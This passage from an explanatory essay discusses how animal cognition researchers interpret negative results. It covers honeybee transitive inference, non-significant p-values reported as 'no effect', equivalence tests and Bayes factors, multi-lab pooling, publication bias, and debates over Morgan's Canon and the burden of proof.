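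5. Could the statistics have supported the claim that bees treat B and D alike? Giurfa and colleagues looked for a difference and did not find one, which is not the same as showing that the responses were equal. If 60% of bees really responded to B and 40% to D, a group of 43 would meet the study's strict threshold only about a fifth of the time. Schweinfurth and Frommen recommend equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is too small to matter, or Bayesian methods.

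6. Has another laboratory found the same thing? Martin Giurfa worked on both honeybee studies, and it seems that nobody else has repeated either of them.

The second question matters most for how much the failures should change someone's estimate. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that honeybees can do transitive inference, and 60% likely that bees with this ability would still have failed both studies, whether by forgetting the middle pairs or for some other reason. If bees without the ability were certain to fail, the two failures would lower the estimate from 50% to about 38%. The studies give much stronger support to the narrower claim that honeybees do not rank five items after the kinds of training they have had so far.

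Because journals prefer positive findings, the published record may understate the evidence for a cognitive limit in honeybees. Bonin and Bshary observe that researchers seldom report negative results on transitive inference. A laboratory that saw honeybees choose B over D would have had little trouble publishing the result, so any unpublished experiments are more likely to be ones in which the bees failed.

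Schweinfurth and Frommen would reserve peer-reviewed journals for negative findings that come with evidence that they are true, and send doubtful ones to specialised journals or online platforms. This would keep the main journals easier to read, but it works only if researchers also check those other outlets. A team planning to train bees one pair a day would want to know that someone had already tried it, even if that attempt had been too small to be conclusive.

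### What else bees can do

Honeybees succeed at some demanding tasks. Giurfa and colleagues point out that they can learn to judge whether two things are the same or different, or whether one is above another, and that researchers have credited them with a sense of number. These successes make it unlikely that bees fail the transitive task because they are poor learners in general.

Apparent successes at number tasks need as much scrutiny as failures. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained 20 honeybees to choose displays with either more or fewer shapes. The bees chose correctly 71% of the time when shown new shapes. But displays with more shapes usually have longer edges overall and more changes between light and dark. When the researchers set these cues against number, the bees followed number only 37%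 of the time.

A more recent study disputes this criticism. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* (2026) reports that the university's researchers judged the displays by what a bee can see, and found that sensitivity to such visual patterns did not explain the bees' choices. Scarlett Howard, who presents the new findings there, and Andrew Barron, who worked on the 2021 study, have also written together about cognitive limits.

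Bumblebees, which are related to honeybees, seem able to reason by exclusion. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* (Martin-Ordas, 2024) reports three experiments with 30 bees in each. In one, a bee learned that sugar was always on one of two particular paper strips out of three. It then touched one strip of that pair and found only water. When offered all three strips, bees mostly chose the other strip of the pair. This probably wasn't just because touching the first strip drew their attention to that side, since when the empty strip was in the middle, they still chose the correct outer strip 64% of the time and the wrong one 23%. This task requires a bee to use something it learned a few seconds earlier, whereas the transitive task requires it to remember four pairs.

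The most useful comparison is with judging size. *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees* reports that bees learned to choose the larger, or the smaller, of two shapes, even though the same shape could be right in one trial and wrong in another. They then applied the rule to new shapes and colours. B, C and D also switch between right and wrong in the transitive task, so switching alone cannot explain why honeybees fail it. But a bee can see which of two shapes is larger, whereas it has to work out the order from A to E from memory. The clearest test would therefore be to train honeybees until they remember all four pairs at once, perhaps by teaching them one pair a day as with the wasps, and then offer them B and D.

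## How 283 papers reported a result that was not significant

Many researchers, like those who studied the honeybees, find that a difference is "not significant" and conclude that there is "no difference". This is one way a failure to find an ability becomes a published claim that the ability is absent.

A significance test evaluates a precise claim called the statistical null hypothesis, usually that an animal is performing at chance or that two groups do not differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

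A p-value above 0.05 means only that the result would not be very surprising if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and the result might be just as unsurprising if the animal had the ability. To judge that, researchers need to know the study's power, the probability that it would give a significant result if an effect of a stated size existed. A study with 80% power to detect an effect will miss it one time in five.

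### Twelve choices between two cups

Suppose an animal chooses between two cups 12 times, and each time only one cup contains food. An animal that guesses will get at least nine right about 7% of the time and at least ten right about 2% of the time, so it takes ten correct choices to beat chance at the 5% level. An animal that has learned something about the task and has a 70% chance of choosing correctly each time will get at least ten right only about 25% of the time. The test therefore has a power of about 25%, and about three out of four such animals will fail it.

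A guessing animal gets exactly seven right 19% of the time, and an animal with 70% accuracy does so 16% of the time. Seven right therefore favours guessing over 70% accuracy by a factor of only about 1.2, which by Bayes' rule would lower a 50% estimate that the animal has the ability to 45%. A researcher might still report that the animal chose at random, because the p-value is 0.39, which is not close to significant.

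Nine correct choices are also not significant (p = 0.07), yet an animal with 70% accuracy is about 4.5 times as likely to get nine right as one that is guessing. A researcher who reports this result as a failure treats evidence for the ability as evidence against it. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, warns that a non-significant result can even favour the theory people use it to reject.

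Even a very high p-value does not show that there is no effect. Dienes describes many simulated repeats of an experiment with a real effect and 50% power. One repeat gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817, although the effect had not changed.

### What the researchers wrote

In *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers describe such results. They searched 18 journals, a preprint server and a service that recommends papers on animal science. Working backwards from March 2021, they looked in each source for 15 papers whose title or abstract made a negative claim based on a non-significant result. Nine coders recorded the wording of each claim, the matching sentence in the results section and the p-value, and a second coder checked every paper. The team collected 302 papers and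 kept 283. Most of the 19 they dropped had no significance test behind the claim.

| Where the claim appeared | Claims | Worded as "no effect" | Worded as "not significant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 44 | 84% | 0% |
| Abstracts | 278 | 63% | 26% |
| Results sections | 276 | 41% | About half |

The remaining claims were ambiguous or hedged, or described the groups as similar. Fewer than 5% of the papers discussed the size of the effect, which readers need to judge whether a study missed anything important.

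Of 119 results that papers correctly described as not significant in the results section, 67 became "no effect" in the abstract. Farrar and colleagues suggest that length limits on abstracts and the rewards for bold claims may be partly responsible.

They also caution that loose wording does not always reflect a wrong inference. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of this kind of testing, wrote of "accepting" the null hypothesis as shorthand. If researchers write "there was no difference" and both they and their readers understand "no significant difference", the fault is imprecision. The coding was also strict, because it counted phrases such as "we did not find an effect", which many readers would think fair, as claims of no effect. Of the 63 statements about what a result meant for the researchers' theory, 71% included a qualification such as "these results suggest". The 84% figure therefore measures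 wording, and nobody yet knows how often readers draw the wrong conclusion from that wording, though people often read only a paper's title.

The problem extends beyond animal research. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect, though they also counted softer phrases such as "the groups were similar" as errors. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. The rates did not differ significantly between the three years, but they may still have changed.

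### What the p-values suggest about power

Farrar and colleagues also checked the p-values for signs of missed effects. If a null hypothesis is true, every p-value is equally likely, so if all the null hypotheses in these papers had been true, the values above 0.05 should have been spread evenly. If some effects were real but the studies had too little power to detect them, there should have been a surplus of smaller values. The 198 exact p-values they found above 0.05 were not spread evenly. There was a surplus below 0.3, as missed effects would produce, and another above 0.95, which probably came from corrections for running several tests or from tests on very small samples.

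The team then ran four simulations of research in which 80% of the predicted effects were real, setting the power of every study at 10%, 33%, 50% or 80%. With 10% power, 8% of the non-significant p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.10, and with higher power, 15% to 20% did. In the real papers, the figure was 5.6%. This figure is consistent with low power but can't be used to measure it, because researchers often call a p-value in this range a "trend" instead of a negative result, so many near misses would never have entered the sample.

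In a review cited by Schweinfurth and Frommen, only 10–20% of studies of animal behaviour had more than 80% power. Tecwyn reports in *Doing Reliable Research in Comparative Psychology* that experiments in 63 papers on animals' understanding of physical objects tested a median of seven individuals.

### When one species passes and another fails

A related mistake is to conclude that two species differ because one result was significant and the other was not. Suppose an animal of one species gets ten of the 12 choices right and an animal of another species gets seven. The first result is significantly better than chance and the second is not, but a test that directly compares ten with seven gives a p-value of 0.37. That is little reason to think that even these two animals differ, let alone their species.

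In one title that Farrar and colleagues classified as "no effect", researchers claimed that common marmosets judge how people treat one another but Japanese monkeys do not. A claim like this needs a direct comparison between the species. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* reports such a comparison. At four months old, seven wolves followed a person's pointing no better than chance, while seven dogs did better than chance. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.049). As adults, both wolves and dogs did better than chance, so the wolves' earlier failure did not show that wolves cannot learn to follow pointing.

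Even a direct comparison may mislead if the two species live in different places. Tecwyn describes a test of self-control in which squirrel monkeys were correct 60% of the time in Edinburgh and 5% of the time in Kyoto. If the monkeys in Kyoto had been capuchins, researchers would probably have reported a difference between species.

### Deciding how small an effect matters

No study of a sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, and Murphy and colleagues argue that an effect of exactly zero hardly ever occurs anyway. What researchers can do is decide on the smallest effect worth detecting and then test whether the data rule out anything that large. This is called an equivalence test. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, explain it with an invented trial in which 664 people with back pain either take a meditation class or go on a waiting list. The steps are:

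1. Before collecting any data, choose the smallest difference that would matter. On the 100-millimetre scale that patients use to rate their pain, this is 9 millimetres, the point at which people say they feel slightly better.
2. Test whether the data rule out the possibility that meditation reduces pain by 9 millimetres or more.
3. Test whether the data rule out the possibility that it increases pain by 9 millimetres or more.
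4. If both tests are significant, conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

In the invented data, pain fell by 2.3 millimetres in the meditation group and by 0.4 in the other. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.10, which by itself would have left open whether meditation made a difference. Both equivalence tests were significant, with p-values below 0.001, so the researchers could conclude that any effect of meditation was too small for a patient to notice.

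For the animal choosing between cups, the natural question is only whether its accuracy reaches some chosen level. If that level is 70%, an ordinary significance test and a second test against 70% divide the possible scores into three groups.

| | 12 choices | 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | 10 or more correct | 26 or more correct |
| Worse than 70% accuracy | 5 or fewer correct | 22 or fewer correct |
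| Undecided | 6 to 9 correct | 23 to 25 correct |
| Chance that a guessing animal's score is undecided | 59% | 17% |
| Chance that an animal with 70% accuracy has an undecided score | 71% | 16% |

With 12 choices, most scores are inconclusive, whichever kind of animal takes the test. Increasing the number of choices to 40 makes most scores conclusive and raises the power to detect 70% accuracy to 81%.

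Equivalence tests need large samples. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates how many subjects researchers need to show that two groups are alike, with 80% power, if there is really no difference between them. To rule out a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large, they need 28 in each group. To rule out 0.5 they need 70, and few laboratories have that many parrots. When researchers can't use theory to decide which effects matter, Lakens suggests setting the limit at the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. This makes clear what a study can rule out, but with seven animals the limit would be so wide that passing the test would mean very little.

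### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor, such as the 1.2 for seven correct choices out of 12, measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Dienes recommends Bayes factors because they show whether a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis or favors neither hypothesis. By a common convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for the first hypothesis, a factor below one third is substantial evidence for the second, and anything in between is weak evidence.

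By this standard, 12 choices are often too few. A guessing animal gets six, seven or eight right about 54% of the time, and each of those scores is weak evidence. A score of six, the average for a guessing animal, is 2.8 times as likely from guessing as from 70% accuracy, whereas 20 right out of 40 is 33 times as likely.

Unlike power, a Bayes factor also depends on the score the animal got. In *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (2017), Dienes and Mclatchie show that a non-significant result from a high-powered study may be no evidence for the null hypothesis, while one from a low-powered study may be substantial evidence for it. In the cup test with 40 choices and 81% power, 24 correct choices are not significant but favour guessing by a factor of only 1.1. In the cup test with 12 choices and 25% power, five correct choices favour guessing by a factor of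 6.6.

Researchers have to state what accuracy the ability predicts, which is difficult because few theories of animal minds predict a figure as exact as 70%. If the theory makes every accuracy between 50% and 100% equally likely, seven correct choices out of 12 favour guessing by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.2. A vaguer theory is easier to reject, so researchers should settle its predictions before they see the data. An equivalence test also requires them to decide the smallest effect that matters, which Dienes thinks is often the hardest thing to specify.

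Researchers who have calculated Bayes factors for published non-significant results have found that few are strong evidence of no effect. *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis* (Brydges and Bielak, 2019) found that only 15 of 195 such results in the psychology of ageing strongly supported the null hypothesis. Nobody seems to have done the same for the papers that Farrar and colleagues collected, but experiments on seven animals are unlikely to provide much stronger evidence.

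### Controls and larger samples

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can show that an animal was guessing, but not why. Farrar and colleagues note that researchers can rarely reduce a claim about an animal's mind to a single choice between two statistical hypotheses. Researchers need a positive control, like the food that magpies picked up from beside the shiny objects, to connect the statistical result to the claim about the animal's mind.

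Laboratories can remedy small samples by pooling their animals. In the first study by ManyPrimates, a network of primate researchers, laboratories at 11 sites tested the short-term memory of 176 animals from 12 species. *ManyFishes* lists similar networks for birds, dogs, goats and otters.

The dog network's first study, *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024), pooled results from 20 sites in eight countries, which tested 704 dogs with the same procedure. An experimenter hid food under one of two cups and pointed to it, either while calling the dog's name and looking at it or after clearing their throat and looking at the floor. Before these trials, each dog watched someone put food in a cup and had to choose that cup in at least four of six consecutive attempts, which showed that it could see the cups, wanted the food and understood how to get it. In another condition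 nobody pointed, to check whether dogs were finding the food by smell. Each site sent in videos so that the organisers could correct differences in procedure, and 455 dogs completed the tests.

*ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) reported that the dogs followed both kinds of pointing more often than chance, with no significant difference between the two, and that the result was consistent across sites. Even so, this doesn't prove that calling the dog's name had no effect. But a comparison within 455 dogs can reliably detect a difference about a tenth as large as a comparison within seven can, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

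Pooling data, like any other way of enlarging a sample, does not help if the test is unsuitable for the species, and it does not always explain why two laboratories disagree. Boyle (2021), in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition*, points out that if one group of chimpanzees passes a test and another fails it, both results may be correct. The ability may depend on how an animal grew up, so it could be present only in the first group. However, a pooled study lets researchers record such differences between animals and sites and test whether they affect the results.

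### Which negative results to publish

Schweinfurth and Frommen would require evidence such as a successful positive control, an adequate sample, and an equivalence test or Bayes factor before a peer-reviewed journal publishes a negative finding. They reject the idea that researchers can learn something from every failed study. An experiment may fail because of the apparatus, the training or the choice of animals, and if the researchers were careless, nobody can tell which to change next time.

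They also think that false negatives do harm. For example, studies of whether events such as transport distress animals often have too little statistical power, so they may miss preventable suffering. They add that readers already have more papers than they can assess, especially on species they do not know well.

The objection is that this would deepen publication bias, journals' existing preference for positive findings. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* reports that reviewers already ask for more control experiments when a finding is negative than when it is positive, and argues that scientists should publish negative results as they are. Bik (2024), in *Publishing negative results is good for science*, adds that other scientists repeat the same work when such results stay unpublished, sometimes using more animals. The two sides also disagree about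 how much has improved. A journal devoted to negative results in biomedicine closed in 2017. Schweinfurth and Frommen write that it closed because its mission was felt to be complete, while *Ten Points* attributes the closure to its failure to find a place in the market.

Schweinfurth and Frommen accept that publication bias is harmful, and give an example. If 20 teams run the same study and only one gets a positive result, that result is most likely a fluke, but nobody can know this unless some of the other 19 publish. Under their proposal, each of those 19 studies might be too small to pass their checks, although together they would be convincing. In the test with cups, one animal getting six out of 12 right is weak evidence of guessing, with a Bayes factor of 2.8, but two such results together favour guessing by a factor of 8. Publishing such studies in specialised journals or online would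 help only if people who combine results look there.

Their checks are good, but applying them only to negative results would make those results harder to publish than positive ones. Registered reports avoid this because reviewers judge the methods, including the controls and sample, before anyone collects data, and the journal then publishes the study whatever the result. Tecwyn reports that 56% of results in psychology's registered reports were null, compared with 4% in standard articles. The journal *Animal Behavior and Cognition* announced the format in 2018, and the dog network used it for its study of pointing, but Tecwyn found that few other researchers in the field had taken it up.

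## Who must prove what

Good statistics can show that an animal was not guessing, but several explanations of what it did may still fit the data. In a court, the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Comparative psychologists and philosophers disagree about who should have that burden in arguments over animal minds, and they have proposed four main rules. Researchers could keep the simplest explanation until it fails, start from whichever explanation has the best evidence so far, treat no explanation as the default, or ask for more or less proof depending on how serious a mistake would be.

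### Keeping the simplest explanation

The usual form of this rule is Morgan's Canon, but people who invoke the Canon do not all mean the same thing. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four versions:

- Prohibitive: researchers should never explain animal behaviour by thoughts, beliefs or emotions. Some behaviourists held this view, but it is much less popular now.
- Conservative: researchers should accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data.
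- Restraining: researchers should not accept a sophisticated explanation while a less sophisticated one fits, but they need not accept the less sophisticated one either.
- Cautionary: the Canon only reminds students of past mistakes, such as the one about Clever Hans.

Most explicit statements of the Canon are conservative, though Fitzpatrick suspects that many people who make them follow the restraining version in practice. After an inconclusive experiment, a follower of the restraining version leaves the question open, while a follower of the conservative version concludes that the animal lacks the ability. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, argued that simpler processes could explain the existing experiments on animal metacognition (the ability to think about one's own mental states) and inferred, at least provisionally, that animals lack it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair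 denialism", because a critic needs only to think of a simpler explanation, without finding evidence for it.

One argument for the Canon is that people see minds too easily. In a 1944 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost everyone described it in human terms, such as shapes fighting or chasing one another. A rule that favours simple explanations might compensate for this habit. Fitzpatrick replies that researchers who are afraid of jumping to a conclusion can decline to draw one. Psychologists have also erred in the other direction, since many once assumed, without much direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour.

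Fitzpatrick uses Karl von Frisch's discovery that honeybees dance to communicate the location of food as an example of what the Canon might have prevented. Von Frisch took decades to establish this, and throughout that time a simpler explanation was available, that bees merely follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that nobody would have discovered the dance if von Frisch had accepted the simpler explanation at the start. A defender of the Canon could answer that von Frisch only had to test his idea, not believe it. That is fair, but people are less likely to spend decades testing an idea that their field regards as false.

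A better argument for the Canon is that associative learning is very common. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, notes that researchers have found it in every major group of animals they have studied, including fish, reptiles, insects and molluscs. It also contributes to human judgements about causes. If nearly every animal learns by association, an associative explanation of an animal's behaviour should start with a fairly high probability.

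Heyes nevertheless concludes that associative learning should be treated as a contender, "not as a default winner". The evolutionary arguments in its favour apply only to some species. Metacognition is probably too demanding for the brain of a fruit fly, as Fitzpatrick says, but an ape has a large brain and a complicated social life, and is closely related to humans, who think about their own thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia also credits the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich with a warning about circularity. If researchers explain behaviour by association whenever it fits the data, association will look more widespread than it is, and they will then cite this as a reason to favour it again.

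### Several kinds of simplicity

Heyes illustrates the difficulty with an experiment that Victoria Horner, de Waal and their colleagues published in 2011. Six female chimpanzees took turns choosing a plastic token from a bucket. Tokens of one colour earned a slice of banana each for the chooser and a chimpanzee next door, while tokens of the other colour earned a slice only for the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the tokens that fed both animals significantly more often, but chose at random when nobody was next door. Horner and her colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

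Heyes proposes another explanation. The banana slices came wrapped in noisy paper, and each chimpanzee heard it rustle just before she ate. She may therefore have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. A token that fed both chimpanzees produced two lots of rustling instead of one, so the chooser could have preferred it without knowing or caring what her neighbour needed.

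Many people would call the explanation about rustling paper simpler, but Heyes lists at least six things that "simpler" could mean. The table shows how she thinks an associative explanation might do on each.

| Kind of simplicity | The simpler explanation | An associative explanation might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | is easier to think of and understand | badly |
| Number of causes | assumes fewer causes or adjustable quantities | well |
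| Repetition | needs a process to run fewer times | badly |
| Evolution | needs fewer evolutionary changes | well |
| Load | uses less memory or energy | badly, at least on memory |
| Uniformity | explains similar behaviour in similar ways | well |

A defender of the Canon would have to show that one kind of simplicity matters more than the others and that it always favours the lower explanation.

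Counting causes, which looks like the best measure of simplicity, does not always favour the lower explanation either, as the philosopher Elliott Sober has shown. Suppose a chimpanzee can use four signs that a rival sees some food, and can respond in three ways. If it learns a separate link from each sign to each response, it needs twelve links. If all the signs lead to one internal state, "the rival sees it", which leads to each response, the chimpanzee needs only seven. With one sign and one response, it needs one link without the internal state and two with it. Which explanation is simpler therefore depends on how much behaviour there is to explain.

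Drawing on Sober, Dacey proposes in *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016) that calling a model of an animal's mind more parsimonious should mean that it is more plausible given what we already know. This would make arguments about parsimony easier to settle, because people could ask what background knowledge makes the model plausible. But simplicity alone would no longer be a reason to prefer one explanation to another.

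### Counting evolutionary changes

Evolutionary simplicity can favour the higher ability, as Sober and de Waal have both pointed out. Imagine that humans and chimpanzees behave alike in some situation, that humans do so because they understand what others see, and that more distant relatives do not behave this way at all. There are two possible histories:

1. Understanding evolved once, in an ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and both species inherited it. This takes one evolutionary change.
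2. Understanding evolved only in the human line, after the two lines had split, and chimpanzees separately evolved some other mechanism that produces the same behaviour. This takes two changes.

If we prefer the evolutionary history with fewer changes, we should conclude that chimpanzees understand seeing too. Biologists reason the same way when they infer that humans and chimpanzees inherited their fingernails from a common ancestor.

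The strength of the argument for a shared origin depends on how likely each change was. Suppose each mechanism had a 10% chance of evolving at each stage. The probability that the ability evolved in the common ancestor and was passed to both species is then 10%, provided neither species later lost it. The probability that the ancestor lacked the ability and each species evolved it separately is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%. A shared origin is therefore about 11 times as likely.

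The result changes if human evolution was unusual. Povinelli and Jesse Bering have argued that the "dramatic resculpting of the human body and brain" over about four million years may have produced new kinds of thinking. Suppose understanding had a 50% chance of evolving in the human line but only 5% in the earlier ancestor, and that chimpanzees had a 50% chance of evolving their own mechanism. The shared history then has a probability of 5% and the separate one about 24%, so separate mechanisms are nearly five times as likely. We therefore have to consider what happened in each line, not just count changes.

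The count also fails if chimpanzees needed no new mechanism. Associative learning is much older than primates, so if it can produce the behaviour, only the human line had to change, and both histories need a single change. But then monkeys should often behave the same way, since they also learn by association. The capuchins that lost their preference for hidden food when they had a head start are some evidence that monkeys do not.

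De Waal argued that we should adopt "cognitive similarity as the default position" for humans and their close relatives (quoted in Andrews and Huss, *Assumptions in animal cognition research*). He coined the word anthropodenial for rejecting in advance the idea that animals share human mental traits. Andrews (2011) reports in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that some people think the field was biased because psychologists had a word for wrongly crediting animals with human traits, anthropomorphism, but none for wrongly denying them.

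De Waal's default is a useful corrective, but it can also mislead. Dewey's *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors* (anthropectomy is another word for withholding human traits from animals) gives the example of a rhesus monkey that smiles at another. An observer who starts by assuming that monkeys are like humans will guess that it is happy. But the smiling monkey then retreats, and ethologists now think it is signalling submission. De Waal helped to establish this, which supports his claim that a human interpretation can be a good starting point if researchers then test it.

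Heyes also wants tests instead of a default, and suggests two for the chimpanzees with the tokens. If they care about others' needs, they should probably favour relatives and friends. If they just like the sound of rustling paper, it should not matter whose cage it comes from. Horner and her colleagues had looked for such differences and found none, which Heyes counts as support for the associative explanation. She admits that their measure may have been too insensitive, so this negative result also needs to be interpreted with care.

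In her other, more direct test, the chooser would hear rustling from the next cage but could see that her neighbour had not unwrapped or received any food. The chooser should keep choosing the same tokens if she likes the sound, but lose that preference if she was choosing them to feed her neighbour.

### Letting the evidence choose the default

Some philosophers think researchers should keep a default but choose it differently. Andrews and Huss observe that the null hypothesis in studies of animal minds is almost always that the animal lacks the ability. A textbook they cite advises students to make the null hypothesis a dull or disappointing outcome. This advice is little help with apes, because some people would be amazed if chimpanzees could think about other minds, and others would be just as amazed if our closest relatives shared none of our special abilities.

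Psychology students also learn that a false positive, or Type I error, is worse than a false negative, or Type II error. Sceptics can use this to argue that it is worse to credit an animal with an ability it lacks than to deny it one that it has. Andrews and Huss reply that people define a Type II error in two ways, and that neither supports the sceptic:

- It may mean failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. This is a mild error, because the researcher has made no false claim. But then a sceptic who cannot reject the null hypothesis may only say "we do not know".
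- It may mean accepting a null hypothesis that is false. The researcher has then made a false claim, that animals lack an ability they have, and this is no better than falsely claiming that they have it.

Sceptics do make such claims. Andrews and Huss quote a 2008 paper in which Povinelli and his colleagues claim that humans evolved the ability to reinterpret the world in symbolic terms and that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". A researcher who writes this is no longer agnostic, and so cannot argue in defence that a false negative is a mild error.

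Mikhalevich (2014) argues in *Experiment and Animal Minds* that philosophers blamed the bias against animals on psychologists' greater fear of false positives and neglected the choice of null hypothesis. She would make the best-supported hypothesis the default instead of the most parsimonious one. A researcher studying flatworms might then begin with associative learning, while one studying some ability in apes might begin with a richer explanation if earlier experiments supported it. She thinks this would remove the bias while keeping the ordinary statistical protection against error. Macphail's presumption that species are equal would not qualify as a default, because he applied it to all vertebrates except humans, whether or not anyone had tested them.

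In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, Dacey (2018) raises the good objection that a hypothesis, once chosen as the default, gets the same protection "whether it wins by an inch or a mile". Suppose the default has a probability of 51% and its rival 49%, and researchers will not give up the default until the rival reaches 95%. A new experiment then produces results that are three times as probable under the rival as under the default. The rival's probability rises to 74%, but researchers still accept the default, which now has a probability of only 26%. If the earlier evidence had slightly favoured the rival, they would have accepted it from the start.

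Mikhalevich could reply that a default with only a small lead should take less evidence to overturn. This would fix the example, but researchers would then be following the probabilities, and calling one explanation the default would add nothing.

### Having no default

Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse an explanation of an animal's behaviour if the evidence gives them no reason to prefer it to an alternative, whether the alternative is more sophisticated or less. Sober similarly thinks we should avoid both anthropomorphism and anthropodenial until observations can distinguish between them.

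Someone with no default hypothesis can still think it very unlikely that fruit flies have metacognition, and need not give every hypothesis a probability of 50%. Fitzpatrick counts any relevant information as evidence, including a species' brain, way of life and close relatives.

The main argument for keeping a default is an analogy with statistics, where researchers must reject a null hypothesis before accepting anything else. In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina (2018) argue that a broad claim such as "this is only association", which they call a pseudo-null hypothesis, should not be treated the same way.

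Their argument starts from what a statistical null hypothesis does. When Hare and his colleagues tested whether a subordinate chimpanzee would go for food that its rival could not see, other things could affect its choice, such as the order of the trials or the side on which the food lay. Experimenters try to keep such influences constant or vary them at random, but they can't eliminate them. The statistical null hypothesis is that these leftover influences account for any difference the experimenters observe. Experimenters know that these influences exist and can estimate their size from how much the animals' choices vary under the same conditions, so it makes sense to credit something else only when the difference is too large for the leftover influences to explain.

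The claim that chimpanzees merely follow learned rules about how others behave differs from a statistical null hypothesis. It does not describe noise that experimenters have tried to control, or predict how the choices will be distributed. Researchers also still disagree about whether chimpanzees have the particular rules they would need. This disagreement begins only after the statistical null hypothesis has been rejected, because both sides accept that subordinates preferred the hidden food and are arguing about why.

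Yet Povinelli and Derek Penn wrote in 2007 that to find evidence of a theory of mind, researchers "must first falsify the null hypothesis" that an animal is using only its ordinary first-order mental states. They also concluded that the available evidence suggested this was true of all nonhuman animals. Bausman and Halina point out that this gives the pseudo-null hypothesis two privileges: researchers must reject it before they accept a rival, and must believe it if they cannot reject it. A statistical null hypothesis usually has only the first privilege, since a non-significant result does not show that it is true.

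Someone could defend the second privilege by saying that people who call a hypothesis the null hypothesis mean only that it was more probable to begin with. Bausman and Halina would accept this as an ordinary argument from evidence, but they want its proponents to give the evidence openly and stop using the word "null".

Dacey adds that a statistical hypothesis describes only how measurements will be distributed, while a model of an animal's mind is supposed to explain those measurements. One model can fit many distributions. A chimpanzee that understands seeing may still choose at random because it is not hungry, so random choices do not refute the model that it understands seeing. Researchers can therefore use a statistical null hypothesis in every experiment without treating any model of the animal's mind as the default. In *Evidence in Default* (2023), Dacey rejects default models in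 all forms, partly because they lead researchers to ask whether to accept or reject one model when they should compare all of them.

Associative learning is also a poor default because people no longer agree about what it includes. Halina argued in 2022 that a powerful form of associative learning could solve the standard tests of causal reasoning. If so, success on those tests can never rule out association, and researchers who insist on ruling it out first will never finish testing. But a form of association that can solve all these tests is not obviously simpler than reasoning. It would be more useful to compare what the two explanations predict about an animal's mistakes, such as those of the pigeons that changed their choices before the reward had switched.

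Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, suggests that the division between associative and cognitive explanations arises from how psychologists come up with hypotheses, borrowing some by analogy from human psychology and others from the theory of associative learning. Both are good sources of ideas to test, but we cannot judge whether an idea is true by where it came from.

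Defenders of the Canon worry that without a default assumption, researchers will again attribute minds to animals too readily. Karin-D'Arcy, who had tried to repeat the experiment with competing chimpanzees, wrote in 2005 that the Canon pressures psychologists "to produce better science". Fitzpatrick replies that there is no reason to apply the pressure in only one direction, because those who favour simple explanations also need to look for alternatives.

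A harder problem is that Evidentialism does not specify how to weigh the evidence, so two careful researchers may reach different conclusions from the same experiments. They can reduce the disagreement by stating in advance how probable they think each explanation is and what it predicts. Others can then see whether the researchers disagree about the animal, the test or the starting probabilities. This seems better than treating one side's view as the default, and makes Evidentialism the best of these rules for deciding what to believe.

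### Letting the cost of error set the standard

People sometimes have to act before the evidence settles a question. In December 2013, lawyers asked a court in New York State to make the owner of a chimpanzee called Tommy justify keeping him alone in a dark shed. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they relied partly on research into chimpanzees' minds to argue that solitary confinement harmed him. A judge cannot wait for psychologists to agree, and doing nothing would mean deciding to leave Tommy in the shed.

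Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on uncertain evidence. Birch (2017), in *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, argues that this risk is acute for scientists who advise on animal welfare, because their decision whether to affirm that animals have some mental state has serious consequences for the animals. The burden of proof should therefore depend on how morally serious a mistake would be. Birch tentatively proposes that an adviser should affirm that a species has a mental state if, given what the adviser knows, affirming it would lead to higher expected total welfare than not affirming it.

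Let p be the probability that the animal has the mental state, B the welfare gained by affirming the state if the animal has it, and C the welfare lost by affirming it if the animal does not. Under the rule, the adviser should affirm the state when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (B + C).

Birch develops the rule from two cases, pain and cognitive enrichment, which means giving captive animals problems to solve. In both, wrongly denying the ability harms the animal, by leaving its pain untreated or leaving it with nothing to do. But the two errors need not be equally serious in both cases, as these invented figures illustrate.

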